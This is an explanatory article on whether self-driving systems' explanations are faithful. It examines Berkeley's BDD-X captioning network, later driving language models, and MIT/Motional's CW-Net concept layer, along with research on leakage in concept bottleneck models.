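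The last version has its own attention map and no penalty, and the group calls its output a rationalization. The name is slightly misleading, because this version still receives the controller's two predictions and applies its map to the output of the convolutional layers. *ADAPT* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes those video features as coming from the network trained to predict the controls. All three versions therefore seem to use hidden units shaped by training to predict the controls. The experiment tests whether aligning the attention maps helps, which is a narrower question than whether access to the controller's internal state helps.

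### Reasons from people who were not driving

The group collected the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation data set, or BDD-X, to teach the second network to write. It has 6,984 dashcam videos of people driving, each about 40 seconds long, or 77 hours in total. Kim and colleagues count 26,228 annotated actions, or 3.8 per video. The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had passed a test and knew American road rules. They watched each video, imagined themselves as driving instructors, and typed what the driver did into one box and why into another. One worker wrote that a car was moving left "because the school bus in front of it is stopping".

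Some of the reasons show close observation, such as one about a driver who pulled left to avoid a large pothole, but most repeat a few ideas. The word "traffic" appears 7,486 times in the explanations, "light" 6,116 times and "clear" 3,660 times, while "pedestrian" appears 649 times. The explanations used for training contain only 1,668 different words. According to *X-Blocks* (2026), BDD-X is still a standard benchmark for driving explanations, and an action and its reason together average 13.8 words.

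None of these reasons comes from the drivers, and the group doubted that it could get drivers to justify everything they did. The group also lacks what it calls a "real ground truth" for the controller. Researchers can save the controller's hidden units for every frame, but these are numbers that an annotator couldn't copy into the box as reasons.

The controller also was not driving the cars in the videos. It only predicted acceleration and course, while the videos showed what the human drivers did. Imagine a clip in which the driver brakes for a red light, but the controller misses the light and predicts a steady speed. The second network is still trained to write "because the light is red". Its inputs include the controller's predicted acceleration, which could reveal the mistake, but training does not reward it for detecting mistakes. It therefore learns to write the human's reason even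 for frames where the controller was wrong, which are the frames an engineer most needs explained.

### What the scores showed

Kim and colleagues used three automatic scores to compare the generated sentences with the annotators'. The most informative here is CIDEr, which measures how many words and short runs of words two sentences share and gives more credit for runs that are rare in the data set. Scores can go well above 100. If an annotator wrote "because the light is red", then "because the light is green" would score well because it shares a run of four words, while "since the signal ahead has changed" would score close to zero.

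The group also measured how well people agree with each other. Two workers annotated each of 998 videos, and where they had marked roughly the same stretch of video, their explanations scored 97.49 against each other. An explanation picked at random scored 28.39. In 165 clips the two workers had described the action in identical words, and their explanations for these clips scored 200.72. An explanation taken from a different video with the same action description scored 136.72, about two-thirds of the score for two people explaining the same clip.

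The main results for the explanations were as follows. The human judgments cover only some of the versions.

| Link to the controller's attention | λ_c | CIDEr | Accepted by human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.99 | 64.0% |
| Shared map | 0 | 62.24 | |
| Shared map | 100 | 66.09 | 62.4% |
| Penalty | 0 | 64.19 | |
| Penalty | 100 | 69.52 | 66.0% |

The best linked version beat the unlinked one by about 7.5 points, but the two also differed in λ_c. With λ_c at 0 for both, the penalty raised the score by only 2.2 points, and the shared map raised it by 0.25. The rest of the gain came as the controller's attention became sparser. A concentrated map may well guide the sentence network better than a diffuse one, but the group reports no unlinked version with λ_c at 100, so it is unclear how much the link contributed.

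A standard video-captioning network that used the same convolutional layers but did not receive the controller's predictions scored 53.35. The unlinked version scored 8.6 points higher, a larger gap than the one between the unlinked version and the best linked one. The comparison is loose because the networks also differ in design. Still, it fits the result for borrowed explanations, since in both cases information about what the car did helps a lot in producing a reason that people would give.

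For the human evaluation, the group picked 250 stretches of video at random and showed the explanations to three judges. An explanation passed if at least two judges rated it correct. The differences between versions are too small for a sample of this size. The standard error of a pass rate near 64% is

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 250) ≈ 0.03

or three percentage points, while the versions differ by 1.6 to 3.6 points. Using the same clips for every version can make a comparison more precise, but it does not rescue this one. The penalty version passed on 165 clips and the unlinked version on 160. Even if the verdicts had differed on those five clips and nowhere else, five coin tosses all land the same way once in 16 tries. The judgments therefore do not establish that linking the two networks produced better explanations, or that the penalty works better than a shared map.

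Sparse attention also made the controller worse. Its average error in acceleration was 2.29 m/s² with no sparsity penalty, 2.33 with λ_c at 10, 2.68 at 100 and 5.02 at 1,000. The error in course rose less, from 6.06 to 6.94 degrees. The controller with the best explanation score, at λ_c = 100, had an acceleration error 17% larger than the one with no penalty. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between maps that people can read and controllers that drive well.

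### Does attention alignment make an explanation faithful?

Every score in the Berkeley paper measures agreement with human observers, either with what they wrote or with what they accept. None measures faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation gives the controller's actual reason for acting. Suppose two controllers brake in the same clip, where the light is red and the car ahead is stopping, and one brakes because of the light and the other because of the car. The annotator wrote only one sentence for that clip, so a sentence network that correctly gave each controller's reason would lose points on one of them.

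A better caption score would not solve the problem. *LingoQA* (2023), from the British driving-software company Wayve, introduced an automatic judge of answers about driving scenes whose ratings have a rank correlation of 0.95 with human ratings. BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr, the scores Kim and colleagues used, correlate much less closely with human ratings. Wayve's judge is therefore a better measure of plausibility, but it still measures only how plausible an answer is.

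Kim and colleagues base their argument for alignment on the controller's design as well as the scores. They say that regions without attention cannot affect the command, so the regions with attention must contain whatever caused it. A sentence network that draws on the same regions will at least describe evidence that could have affected the command. In one example of the benefit, the controller's attention was on the vehicle in front, and the linked versions wrote that the car ahead was moving slowly. The unlinked version, whose attention had missed that vehicle, wrote that the car was turning right.

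This is a good argument that alignment can stop the sentence network from basing its explanation on something the controller ignored. But alignment cannot identify which of the attended regions the controller used. Kim and Canny's causal filtering was meant to do that, but Kim and colleagues left it for future work. Even if we knew the region, we wouldn't know what the controller found there. Each of the 240 cells covers a patch about 8 pixels square in the shrunken image, enough to contain a distant car and the traffic light above it. The sentence network could name either, and training favours the one annotators usually mention.

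Kim and colleagues read the higher CIDEr scores as a sign that grounding sentences in the controller's state brings them closer to human explanations. But the scores may have risen because the controller's attention map gives the sentence network a useful hint about where to look, whatever the controller did with that information. The controller learned to copy human drivers, so its map marks the parts of a scene that matter to human driving, and the annotators were explaining human driving too. Researchers could test this by training a second controller from a different random start and aligning the sentence network with that controller's map instead. If the scores stayed as high, the gain would have little to do with the particular controller that the sentences are supposed to explain. The paper does not report such a test.

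The shared map also poses a problem for the argument. It ties the sentence most tightly to the controller, yet it scored below the penalty version on CIDEr and had the lowest pass rate with the judges, though the difference in pass rates may be chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller gives weight to places where something important could be, such as a corner where there might have been a stop sign, and that this interferes with the sentence network. If they are right, giving weight to an empty corner was part of the controller's computation, and an explanation that mentioned it would have been more faithful. It would also have scored worse, because annotators rarely write "because there was no stop sign on the corner".

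### Later narrators

Later systems raised the caption scores a great deal, mostly by using stronger language models and sharing more of the network between captioning and control.

Jin and colleagues objected that Berkeley's sentence network had to work with features made for another task. Their system, ADAPT, trains both tasks together, with one video encoder feeding two separate heads. One head writes the action and the reason, and the other predicts speed and course. The text head has access to everything in the shared encoder but nothing inside the control head, which computes the command. ADAPT learned its sentences from BDD-X, the same training target Berkeley's network used.

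ADAPT's explanations scored 102.6 on CIDEr, and 89.7 when the researchers removed the control head and trained on captions alone. Learning to predict the controls evidently gave the encoder features useful for writing captions. This does not show that the captions report what the control head did with those features. Human judges accepted 90.3% of ADAPT's reasons and 66.0% of Berkeley's, but the figures are not directly comparable because ADAPT's judges saw each reason next to the annotator's correct description of the action, while Berkeley's saw the reason without any description.

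Jin and colleagues also built a version for real cars, which takes the last few seconds of video from the front camera and speaks its sentences aloud. It requires no input from the driving software. A passenger would hear a fluent reason for each manoeuvre, but that reason would be a rationalization by Berkeley's definition.

*DriveGPT4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses one language model both to drive and to explain its driving. The model takes eight frames of video and the current speed, and writes the action, the reason, the next speed and the turning angle as text. The words and the control numbers come from the same hidden units, so the explanation can draw on everything the driving network computes. But the model may still use different information for the explanation than for the controls, because each output has its own training target and no term in the training rewards a reason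 for matching what produced the speed.

BDD-X supplied about 16,000 of DriveGPT4's 56,000 training examples about driving, and ChatGPT wrote the other 40,000. ChatGPT worked from a list of detected objects, the recorded controls and the BDD-X captions, without the video, so its answers were one step further from the driver than the annotators' had been. Its answers also contained no information about DriveGPT4's own computation.

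One of the group's experiments shows how strongly CIDEr depends on wording. They trained a version of the model without the BDD-X answers, and ChatGPT graded its replies to questions about the scenes at 79.4 out of 100, close to the full model's 81.6. On the BDD-X questions, however, its CIDEr score was 10.4, compared with the full model's 99.1. It could answer questions about a road scene but had never learned to phrase reasons the way the Berkeley annotators did.

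About two-thirds of the clips in the test set that Xu and colleagues used show simple situations, such as standing still or driving straight ahead. DriveGPT4 scored 113.2 on these and 57.3 on the hard ones, which include turns and changing traffic lights. Simple clips are the majority, so an average over the whole set mostly reflects scenes in which almost any reasonable observer would give the same reason.

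*RAG-Driver* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), from an Oxford-led team, also used a single model for the action, the reason and the controls, and raised the scores considerably by showing the model examples before it answers. A search program finds two clips in the BDD-X training set that are similar to the current one, and gives the model those clips, their recorded controls and the sentences people wrote about them. The team trained the search program to treat clips as similar when annotators had described them in similar words.

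With the two examples, the CIDEr score for reasons rose from 58.9 to 109.1, so nearly half of the score came from showing the model what people had said about other drives. The error in predicted speed did not improve (0.67 m/s without the examples and 0.69 with them), though the error in course fell by a fifth. Yuan and colleagues call RAG-Driver's explanations introspective, and the model does have access to the hidden units behind its controls. But it was still trained to match BDD-X, and the retrieved sentences make its output even more similar to that dataset.

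RAG-Driver scored higher than the 97.49 that two Berkeley annotators achieved against each other. The clips were different, so this does not prove that the model agrees with people better than people agree among themselves, but it suggests that there was little left to gain on BDD-X by 2024. On 58 examples from London, narrated by a professional driving instructor, the model's score for reasons dropped to 17.1. Both the streets and the instructor's way of talking were unfamiliar to the model, and CIDEr cannot show how much each contributed to the drop.

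In one clip, RAG-Driver generated the explanation that the car was slowing down for a stop sign that did not exist. Yuan and colleagues blame spurious patterns in limited training data. Nobody can tell from the outside where the system went wrong. The model may have predicted a lower speed for some other reason, then mentioned a stop sign because slowing cars and stop signs often appear together in BDD-X. Or its hidden units may have registered a stop sign. The explanation would get the same low caption score in either case, but in the second it would accurately report a perception error, and an engineer would want to keep it.

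In September 2023 Wayve presented LINGO-1, which Fortune (2023) described as explaining how the company's AI is "thinking". Its training data came from expert drivers who talked about their actions and surroundings while they drove on British roads. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that they used the commentary technique of professional driving instructors. Unlike the reasons in BDD-X, which came from observers, these came from the drivers themselves. They still explain how a human drives, which may differ from how a neural network does.

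LINGO-1 produced only language and did not control a car. Wayve gave "Why did you slow down?" as an example question and said the answers let the company evaluate the model's reasoning and its understanding of the scene. The answers are evidence about LINGO-1's understanding, but if a different network slowed the car, its reasons could differ from the ones LINGO-1 gave.

Wayve announced LINGO-2 in April 2024. It used one language model to turn camera data into both a commentary and the trajectory that the car followed, including on public roads. As with DriveGPT4, the model generated its commentary with access to the hidden units that drove the car, but it still learned to produce commentary without any record of its own computation.

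Using one model to both drive and explain does not guarantee that its words match its actions. In *SimLingo* (2025), a later paper from Wayve and the University of Tübingen, Renz, Chen and colleagues trained a driving model to answer questions and to turn instructions such as "drive towards the cone" into a matching path. They warn in the abstract that, unless a model's language is tied to its actions in this way, its answers could be inconsistent with its behaviour. When the same model writes the words and plans the path, researchers can also edit the words and see whether the path changes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) adapts this kind of test to driving.

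## The concept layer tested in a Motional car

A group from MIT and the self-driving company Motional tried to make a planner's decisions depend on the explanation itself, whereas the sentences Berkeley's interpreter generated had no effect on its controller's predictions. Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) puts a set of named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", between a planner's hidden units and its choice of trajectory, and displays those concepts while the car drives. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024) described it in a preprint, and *Nature* published an expanded study in September 2026.

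The concept layer gives a fair account of how the rebuilt planner chooses between trajectories, but not of every time the car brakes. In two of the group's own cases, the car braked for a reason outside the concept layer. The boldest claim for the design, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it" (Tomov, 2026, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*), is therefore too strong for the whole car.

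### Replacing the last layer

The Motional planner scores 146 candidate trajectories and picks the highest-scoring one. Its final layer computes the scores from the hidden units before it, here called h. Motional used an earlier, experimental version of its planner for this work, which Tomov describes as competitive but with notable gaps.

CW-Net changes only the end of this process:

1. The researchers remove the final scoring layer and freeze everything upstream of it, so a given scene still produces the same h.
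2. They add a concept classifier, q, which reads h and gives each named concept an activation between 0 and 1. An activation near 1 means that the classifier has found strong signs of the concept.
3. They add a new scoring layer, g, which takes in the concept activations and scores the candidates.
4. The planner selects the candidate with the highest new score.

In symbols, the number of the chosen trajectory is

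i* = argmax_i [g(q(h))]_i, for i = 1 to 146

where argmax picks out the i with the highest score. The hidden units enter the formula only through q, so whatever influences the new scoring layer has to pass through the concept activations first.

A much smaller version, invented here, shows what this allows. Suppose there are only two candidates, "stop" and "continue", and two concepts, "approaching stopped vehicle" (c₁) and "close to cyclist" (c₂). The new scoring layer computes

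score(stop) = 2c₁ + 2c₂
score(continue) = 1

With c₁ at 0.8 and c₂ at 0.1, stopping scores 1.8 and the planner stops. If an engineer overwrites c₁ with 0.2, stopping scores 0.6 and the planner continues. By changing one number, the engineer can tell that the planner stopped because of the stopped-vehicle concept. But if the concept layer misses a cyclist right in front of the car, leaving both activations close to zero, this planner will keep going.

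Two losses, or measures of error that training tries to reduce, shape the new parts. The concept loss compares each activation with a label:

L_concept = Σ_k ℓ(c_k, y_k)

Here y_k is 1 if concept k applies to the scene and 0 if it does not, and the penalty ℓ grows as the activation moves away from the label. The planning loss compares the rebuilt planner with the original:

L_plan = d(g(c), s₀)

In this outline, s₀ is the original planner's decision on the same scene, and d is a penalty for departing from it. MIT News reports that the team used 130 million example scenes, each with several labelled concepts, and designed CW-Net to mimic the planner's decisions so that the car would drive as well as before.

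The two aims can conflict. For example, the original planner might slow down for a deep puddle when no concept in the layer represents puddles. The rebuilt planner can copy the slowing only if the puddle raises some other activation, perhaps the one for a stopped vehicle. That would lower the planning loss but raise the concept loss, because the scene contains no stopped vehicle. If training uses the planning loss to adjust the classifier, it may settle on a compromise in which the stopped-vehicle unit also responds a little to puddles, so the car would drive well but show the wrong label on its screen.

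The rebuilt planner lost very little driving performance. Its performance was within 1% of the original's in the 2024 preprint, and Tomov also reports a difference of less than 1% in benchmarks against leading driving algorithms.

### A version that leaves the original planner in charge

Kenny and colleagues also describe a parallel version of CW-Net, in which the original scoring layer still chooses the trajectory. The concept classifier reads the same hidden units, but its output goes only to the display.

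Someone watching the screen could not tell the two versions apart. In the small example, overwriting c₁ would change the rebuilt planner's decision but not the parallel version's, because the original scoring layer never receives c₁. The parallel version is therefore a post-hoc explanation. Like a probe, it can show that the hidden units contain information about a stopped vehicle, but not that the planner used that information.

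The clear advantage of the parallel version is that it interprets the planner that actually makes the driving decisions. The rebuilt version guarantees that the concepts affect the decision, but only by replacing the original planner with a new one. Neither version shows an engineer what causes the original planner's decisions.

CW-Net grew out of PW-Net, or prototype-wrapper network, which also wraps new layers around an already trained network. PW-Net compares the current situation with a small set of prototypes, example situations chosen by people, and bases its action on how similar they are. The explanation is therefore "this scene is like that one", and the viewer has to guess which similarity matters. Two pictures of a junction might be alike because of the traffic light, the car ahead or the shape of the road. Naming a concept removes this guesswork, but it requires many labelled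 scenes and a classifier accurate enough for its labels to be trusted.

### Parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist

The published accounts differ on where the car was tested. Kenny and colleagues ran the three road cases in the 2024 preprint on a closed course or a private lot, and MIT News also places the road tests on a private track. Tomov writes that the team collected data on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that a person drove the car manually for the public-road recordings in one of the later user studies. Most likely, the planner drove on closed sites and the team recorded traffic in Las Vegas for people to judge.

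In one of the three cases, the car stopped near parked cars. The explanation came from the parallel version, so the original scoring layer made the decision and the displayed concepts had no influence on it. The display could still have given the safety driver a useful idea of what the planner's hidden units contained, but the preprint's claim of causally faithful explanations does not cover this stop. To show that the claim holds here, the researchers would have had to alter the relevant part of h and see whether the original planner drove on, or show that the rebuilt planner stopped in the same place for the same reason.

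The traffic cone incident is better evidence for CW-Net. The car repeatedly stopped near a cone, and the operator assumed the cone was the cause. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. Tomov says the planner was "hallucinating" one based on its training data, and that the explanation helped the researchers understand, predict and eventually resolve the behaviour.

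Removing the cone ruled out the operator's theory but did not prove the alternative, because the car would also have kept stopping if it had been reacting to a mark on the road or a distant wall. The rebuilt planner allows a more direct test. An engineer can set the stopped-vehicle activation to zero, hold the other activations fixed and check whether the planner now selects a trajectory that keeps the car moving. If it does, the concept was necessary for that stop, but the engineer would still have to find out what in the scene had raised the activation.

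The hallucinated "stopped vehicle" may have come from the frozen hidden units, in which case the original planner probably had the same problem. Or the concept classifier, which is new in the rebuilt planner, may have misread hidden units that were fine. Running the original planner at the same spot would help show which part was at fault. If it drove past without stopping, the repair should start with CW-Net.

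The cyclist case is the most worrying of the three. The car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, so the safety driver inferred that the planner had accounted for the cyclist. But the activation for the cyclist concept stayed below 1%. The driver noticed the mismatch and became more cautious.

According to The Rundown, later analysis showed that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not configured to take in information about cyclists. MIT News reports that the planner chose a trajectory that would have ended in a collision. A rule-based backup system overrode it and braked when the car got too close.

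To an observer, the car had passed the test every time. The screen gave the driver a reason to doubt a stop that looked competent, which is useful to anyone supervising a test car. But a low activation cannot show that a backup system is braking, or that someone left cyclists out of the planner's inputs, so the investigators had to establish both facts afterwards.

The preprint also mentions a fourth case, in which the explanation was more misleading. The trajectory generator, which produces the candidate trajectories, caused the car to brake. The stopped-vehicle concept was active at the time, so a driver would reasonably have connected it to the braking. A scoring layer can choose only from the candidates it receives. If all of them slow down, the car will slow down whatever the concepts are, and an active concept may have had no effect on the braking.

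### How often the concepts matched their labels

The quality of the concept classifier matters in all of these cases. In the 2024 preprint, its overall accuracy was 54%. Its precision, the share of activations that were correct, was 23%, and its recall, the share of real instances it found, was 77%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31.

Suppose the figures all described a single concept over 1,000 scenes. The concept would be present in about 164 of them. The classifier would detect it in 126 of those, miss it in 38, and raise about 422 false alarms. A classifier that always answered "absent" would be right about 84% of the time, compared with 54% for this one, though it would be useless. The real figures summarize several different concepts, so these counts are only a rough guide, but they show that false alarms were the main problem.

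Some concepts did much worse than the average. The one that the preprint labels "CLOSE" had a precision of 0.10, so nine out of ten of its activations were wrong. "BIKE" had an F1 score of 0.00, which means it correctly identified almost no cyclists.

That score changes how the cyclist test should be interpreted. If the cyclist concept hardly ever worked, its activation would have stayed low with a cyclist in front of the car, whether or not the planner had information about the cyclist. In this case the low activation correctly signaled a problem, because the planner had no information about cyclists. The score of zero may even have had the same cause, since a classifier cannot extract information that never reached the hidden units. But the low activation alone could not show whether the planner lacked the information or the classifier was weak. The investigators could tell because they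 knew how the planner was configured.

Engineers without that knowledge could run a control by training the same kind of classifier on a planner that does receive cyclists as input, then checking whether its cyclist concept becomes active when a cyclist appears. If it did, the concept's inactivity in the first planner would be much more informative.

False alarms are similarly ambiguous. The labels record what is on the road, so the accuracy score counts "approaching stopped vehicle" as an error whenever the road is clear. But if the planner's own hidden units wrongly represent a stopped vehicle, the activation accurately reflects the planner's mistake, which would be useful to an engineer. The score groups such cases with ordinary classifier errors, so the 23% is not a direct measure of faithfulness. Even a perfect score would not establish faithfulness, because a classifier could match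 every label by using information that the original planner ignored.

The 2024 concept scores are old, and the *Nature* study used more data. MIT News says the 130 million examples enable CW-Net to identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, but The Rundown notes that the *Nature* paper's supplementary results still contain concept classification errors, so a readable label does not prove what is on the road.

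### What the display did for people

The 2024 preprint included an online study with 120 people. Participants rated how much they agreed with a wrong explanation of the car's behaviour, on a scale from one to seven. Average agreement was 5.46 without CW-Net's explanations and 3.37 with them.

This is a large shift. The middle of the scale is 4, so people went from believing the wrong explanation to mildly doubting it. That doubt is useful in a safety driver, who can then pay closer attention, but people can doubt a wrong explanation without knowing the right one, as the cyclist test showed.

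The *Nature* paper reports further studies of whether people could predict the car's behaviour. One was an online study with nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts. Another tested situational awareness, meaning how well people understand what is happening around the car and what will happen next. It compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and had 99 participants after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks. The Rundown reports that predictions improved, including for surprising events in the 99-person study.

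Comparing the concepts with speed and steering information was sensible. Any extra information might make people watch more carefully, so an improvement over a blank screen would be less convincing. Speed and steering also describe only what the car is doing now, while "approaching stopped vehicle" gives a clue to what it may do next.

These results support the claim that the display helps people, but they give little evidence that it is faithful. In the 99-person study, the public-road recordings came from manual driving, so the concepts on the screen could not have caused the car's movements in those recordings. A display that named the important objects on the road might also have helped people predict what happened next. Testing the value of faithfulness would require another comparison group, whose display used the same words and layout but took its concepts from the camera image alone.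 The two displays should differ most in cases like the cyclist, where a camera-based display would show "close to cyclist" and reassure the driver at the wrong moment.

The improvement also has not been linked to fewer crashes. According to The Rundown, the group describes CW-Net on its project page as a proof of concept, tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. Drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the screen, and the group says a production display would have to avoid distracting drivers. A warning that takes several seconds to understand may come too late for someone who has to take the wheel, though it may be fine for an engineer reviewing a drive.

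### How far the claim of causal faithfulness goes

Kenny defends the design by arguing that misleading explanations are dangerous in a self-driving car. Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net "provides certain guarantees around the explanations" because it is causally faithful. Tomov contrasts CW-Net with natural-language explanations, which may be easy to understand but may not be accurate.

The contrast is fair because it rests on how the parts are connected, not on how convincing the explanation sounds. Changing the sentence that Berkeley's network wrote would not affect the controller's output, but changing an activation in the rebuilt planner enough to alter the ranking of the candidates makes the planner choose a different trajectory.

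But the guarantee applies only to the planner that contains the concept layer. Suppose a car with the original planner crashes, and investigators run the recording through the rebuilt one, which shows a high activation for "approaching stopped vehicle". They would learn why the rebuilt planner chose its trajectory, but the original planner had direct access to h and may have chosen the same trajectory for a different reason. Even if the two planners drive similarly on average, they could still differ in the unusual scene that led to the crash.

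The group answers the worry about replacing the planner partly by pointing to the small loss in performance. If the rebuilt planner drives practically as well as the original, a company can install it in the original's place. The explanation then concerns the planner that is driving the car, which largely removes the objection for passengers and safety drivers. A company that wants to keep its original planner can use the parallel version, but it loses the causal guarantee. MIT News describes CW-Net as giving explanations without altering the original model. That is true of the frozen layers, but the main version replaces the layer that made the final choice.

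Even in a car with the rebuilt planner, the guarantee covers only one stage of the software. The trajectory generator produces the candidates the planner chooses from, and the backup system can override the choice. To explain a stop completely, the display would need to cover both of these stages as well. It could show, for instance, that the backup had taken over or that every candidate involved braking. Ordinary software can produce both messages by logging overrides and comparing the speeds in the list of trajectories, without interpreting hidden units. In the cyclist test, the safety driver would have learned more from a message that the backup had taken over than from the concept activation.

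The concept layer can identify the concept that tipped the decision, but it can't explain why that concept became active. To find out, an engineer has to go back to the frozen network, whose hidden units are unlabelled. In the cone test, the cause of the activation remained unexplained. CW-Net usefully narrowed the search from the whole planner to the evidence behind one activation, but it left the hardest part of the network as opaque as before.

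In the preprint, the rebuilt planner performed within 1% of the original even though most of the positive activations did not match their labels. This raises a further doubt about what information passes through the concept layer. If the new scoring layer used the concepts as a person reads them, the planner should have treated every false stopped vehicle as real and stopped far too often.

One harmless explanation is that the scoring layer learned to give little weight to unreliable concepts. Another is that the false alarms occurred mostly in scenes where they didn't change the best trajectory. A more worrying possibility is that the activations carry information beyond what their names describe. Each activation is a number between 0 and 1, and the scoring layer can respond to the difference between 0.61 and 0.64, which a driver glancing at the screen would not notice. Small differences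 like this, spread over several concepts, could encode the curve of the road or the car's own speed. The decision would still pass through the concept layer, as designed, but the names on the screen would describe only part of the information behind it.

More accurate concepts might not remove this doubt, because *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) finds that concept accuracy is a poor guide to causal faithfulness.

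## Whether the concept layer carries the decision

Kenny and colleagues call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful because the rebuilt planner's decisions are "based solely on these concept assignments". Researchers had found reasons to doubt this kind of argument years before CW-Net ran in a car. In November 2026, a group including Julie Shah, a co-author of the CW-Net study, measured each concept's effect on CW-Net's output in two simulators and found that concepts absent from the scene changed the output about as much as concepts that were present.

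### How two identical labels can hide different decisions

An invented racing car shows how this can happen. Its concept layer has three units, "straight", "left" and "right", whose values always add up to 1, and its screen displays only the highest. The output layer computes

steering = 5 × (right − left)

where −1 is full left lock and +1 is full right lock. In one scene the track is straight, but the car has drifted towards the right-hand edge. The values are 0.90 for "straight", 0.08 for "left" and 0.02 for "right", so the steering is −0.3, a firm correction to the left. In another scene the car has drifted the other way, the "left" and "right" values trade places, and the steering is +0.3. The screen reads "straight, 90%" both times.

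The concept classifier is right that the track is straight in both scenes, and the decision has passed entirely through the concept layer. Yet overwriting "straight" with 0.1 would not change the steering, because the steering formula doesn't use that value. Displaying all three values would help here, but larger weights could hide the difference again. With a factor of 75 instead of 5, values of 5.2% and 4.8% would produce the same corrections as in these scenes, and a screen that rounds to whole numbers would show both as 5%.

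Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information about the output, y, that the exact concept values ĉ add to the plain yes-or-no concepts c:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H measures uncertainty in bits. If the racing car needs left and right corrections equally often, someone who knows only that the track is straight has one bit of uncertainty about which way the car will steer. The exact values remove that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

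### Concept bottleneck models and their critics

CW-Net is a concept bottleneck model, a network that predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained such networks to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and to identify birds from 112 attributes. These models are attractive because an expert can overwrite a wrong concept and get a better answer. Correcting two concepts cut the typical error in the x-ray grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

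Engineers can train the concept part and the answer part separately or jointly. In joint training, errors in the answer also adjust the concept units. The same paper describes one jointly trained model whose training gave too little weight to the concept labels. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its grades slightly worse. Koh and colleagues concluded that knowing a model's answers and concepts are accurate is not enough to tell whether correcting its concepts will improve its answers.

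*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reduced the x-ray model to a single concept. A comparison model that received the concept's true value had a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. A jointly trained model, which predicted the same concept from the x-ray and then graded from that number alone, had an error between 0.44 and 0.50. The predicted number could be more useful than the true value only if it contained information besides the concept.

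Separate training brought the errors much closer to those of the comparison model, but it does not stop all leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained two units to recognize handwritten 4s and 5s, using images that contained neither digit. They then froze the units and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones from the two units' values alone. The correct answer for both units was always no, which gave no clue to whether a digit was odd or even, so the second network should have been right half the time. It was right 69% of the time. A unit's value reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, and that distance can differ between a 9 and a 1, for example. A "left" unit in a car could carry information about the curve of the road in the same way.

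Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another of their experiments, the answer depended on three independent concepts, but the model had units for only two. It still scored 0.999 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while a network given the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875. Joint training had encoded information about the missing concept in the other units. Any list of road concepts will have gaps, so joint training could cause the same leakage in a planner.

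The small loss of performance in the Motional tests is not evidence that the planner used the concepts as named, because good driving performance cannot rule out leakage. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers that, like CW-Net, have a concept layer on top of a frozen network. They replaced the concepts with random, meaningless combinations of hidden units and still got competitive accuracy. Under certain assumptions, the layer after the concepts can reconstruct the frozen network's hidden units from a modest number of these combinations and produce much the same decisions as the original network.

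The equations in the CW-Net preprint suggest that the scoring layer needs information beyond the labels. The classifier computes a separate set of concept values for each candidate trajectory, and the scoring layer turns each set into one score. But the training labels describe the type of scene, which is the same for every candidate, so if the values contained only those labels, every candidate would get the same score. The planner can choose between candidates only because their concept values differ in ways the labels don't specify. Some of these differences may be sensible, since a path that heads for a parked van fits "approaching stopped vehicle" better than one that swings around it. But nobody has labelled them, and the screen shows only the values for the chosen trajectory.

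One remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a gentler one. They observe that ordinary training requires a unit to encode its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information, in the worst case the entire input. They add a penalty that pulls the unit towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. In the invented racing car example, either remedy would give the output layer the same input for both straight scenes. The explanation would then be accurate, but the car could no longer correct its drift.

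Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues from this kind of loss that some leakage is necessary, because real concept lists are incomplete and a model without leaks will often be too inaccurate to use. He considers leakage benign if the model stays accurate and its answers improve when people correct its concepts. That standard is reasonable for a tool that takes corrections, but it would not help a passenger who reads "straight, 90%" and wants to know which way the car is about to steer.

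Even the benefit for corrections is uncertain. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proved that the conditions Espinosa Zarlenga proposed do not guarantee it. When those conditions very nearly hold, replacing a predicted concept with its true value can still increase the error by any amount. People also tend to correct only a few concepts at a time, and training a model to perform well when every concept is correct did not reliably protect it against partial corrections. Adding a penalty for any single correction that makes the answer worse substantially reduced the harm.

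### Swapping concept values between matched scenes

None of these studies measured how much of a driving decision each concept carries. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues did so with mediation analysis, a method from fields such as medicine and economics that divides an effect among the routes it takes. *Childhood adversity and gestational diabetes*, for example, describes a study of how much adversity in childhood raises the risk of diabetes in pregnancy through body weight and how much through depression. The researchers estimated how the risk would change if body weight among people who had faced adversity shifted to the pattern found in people who had not. In general,

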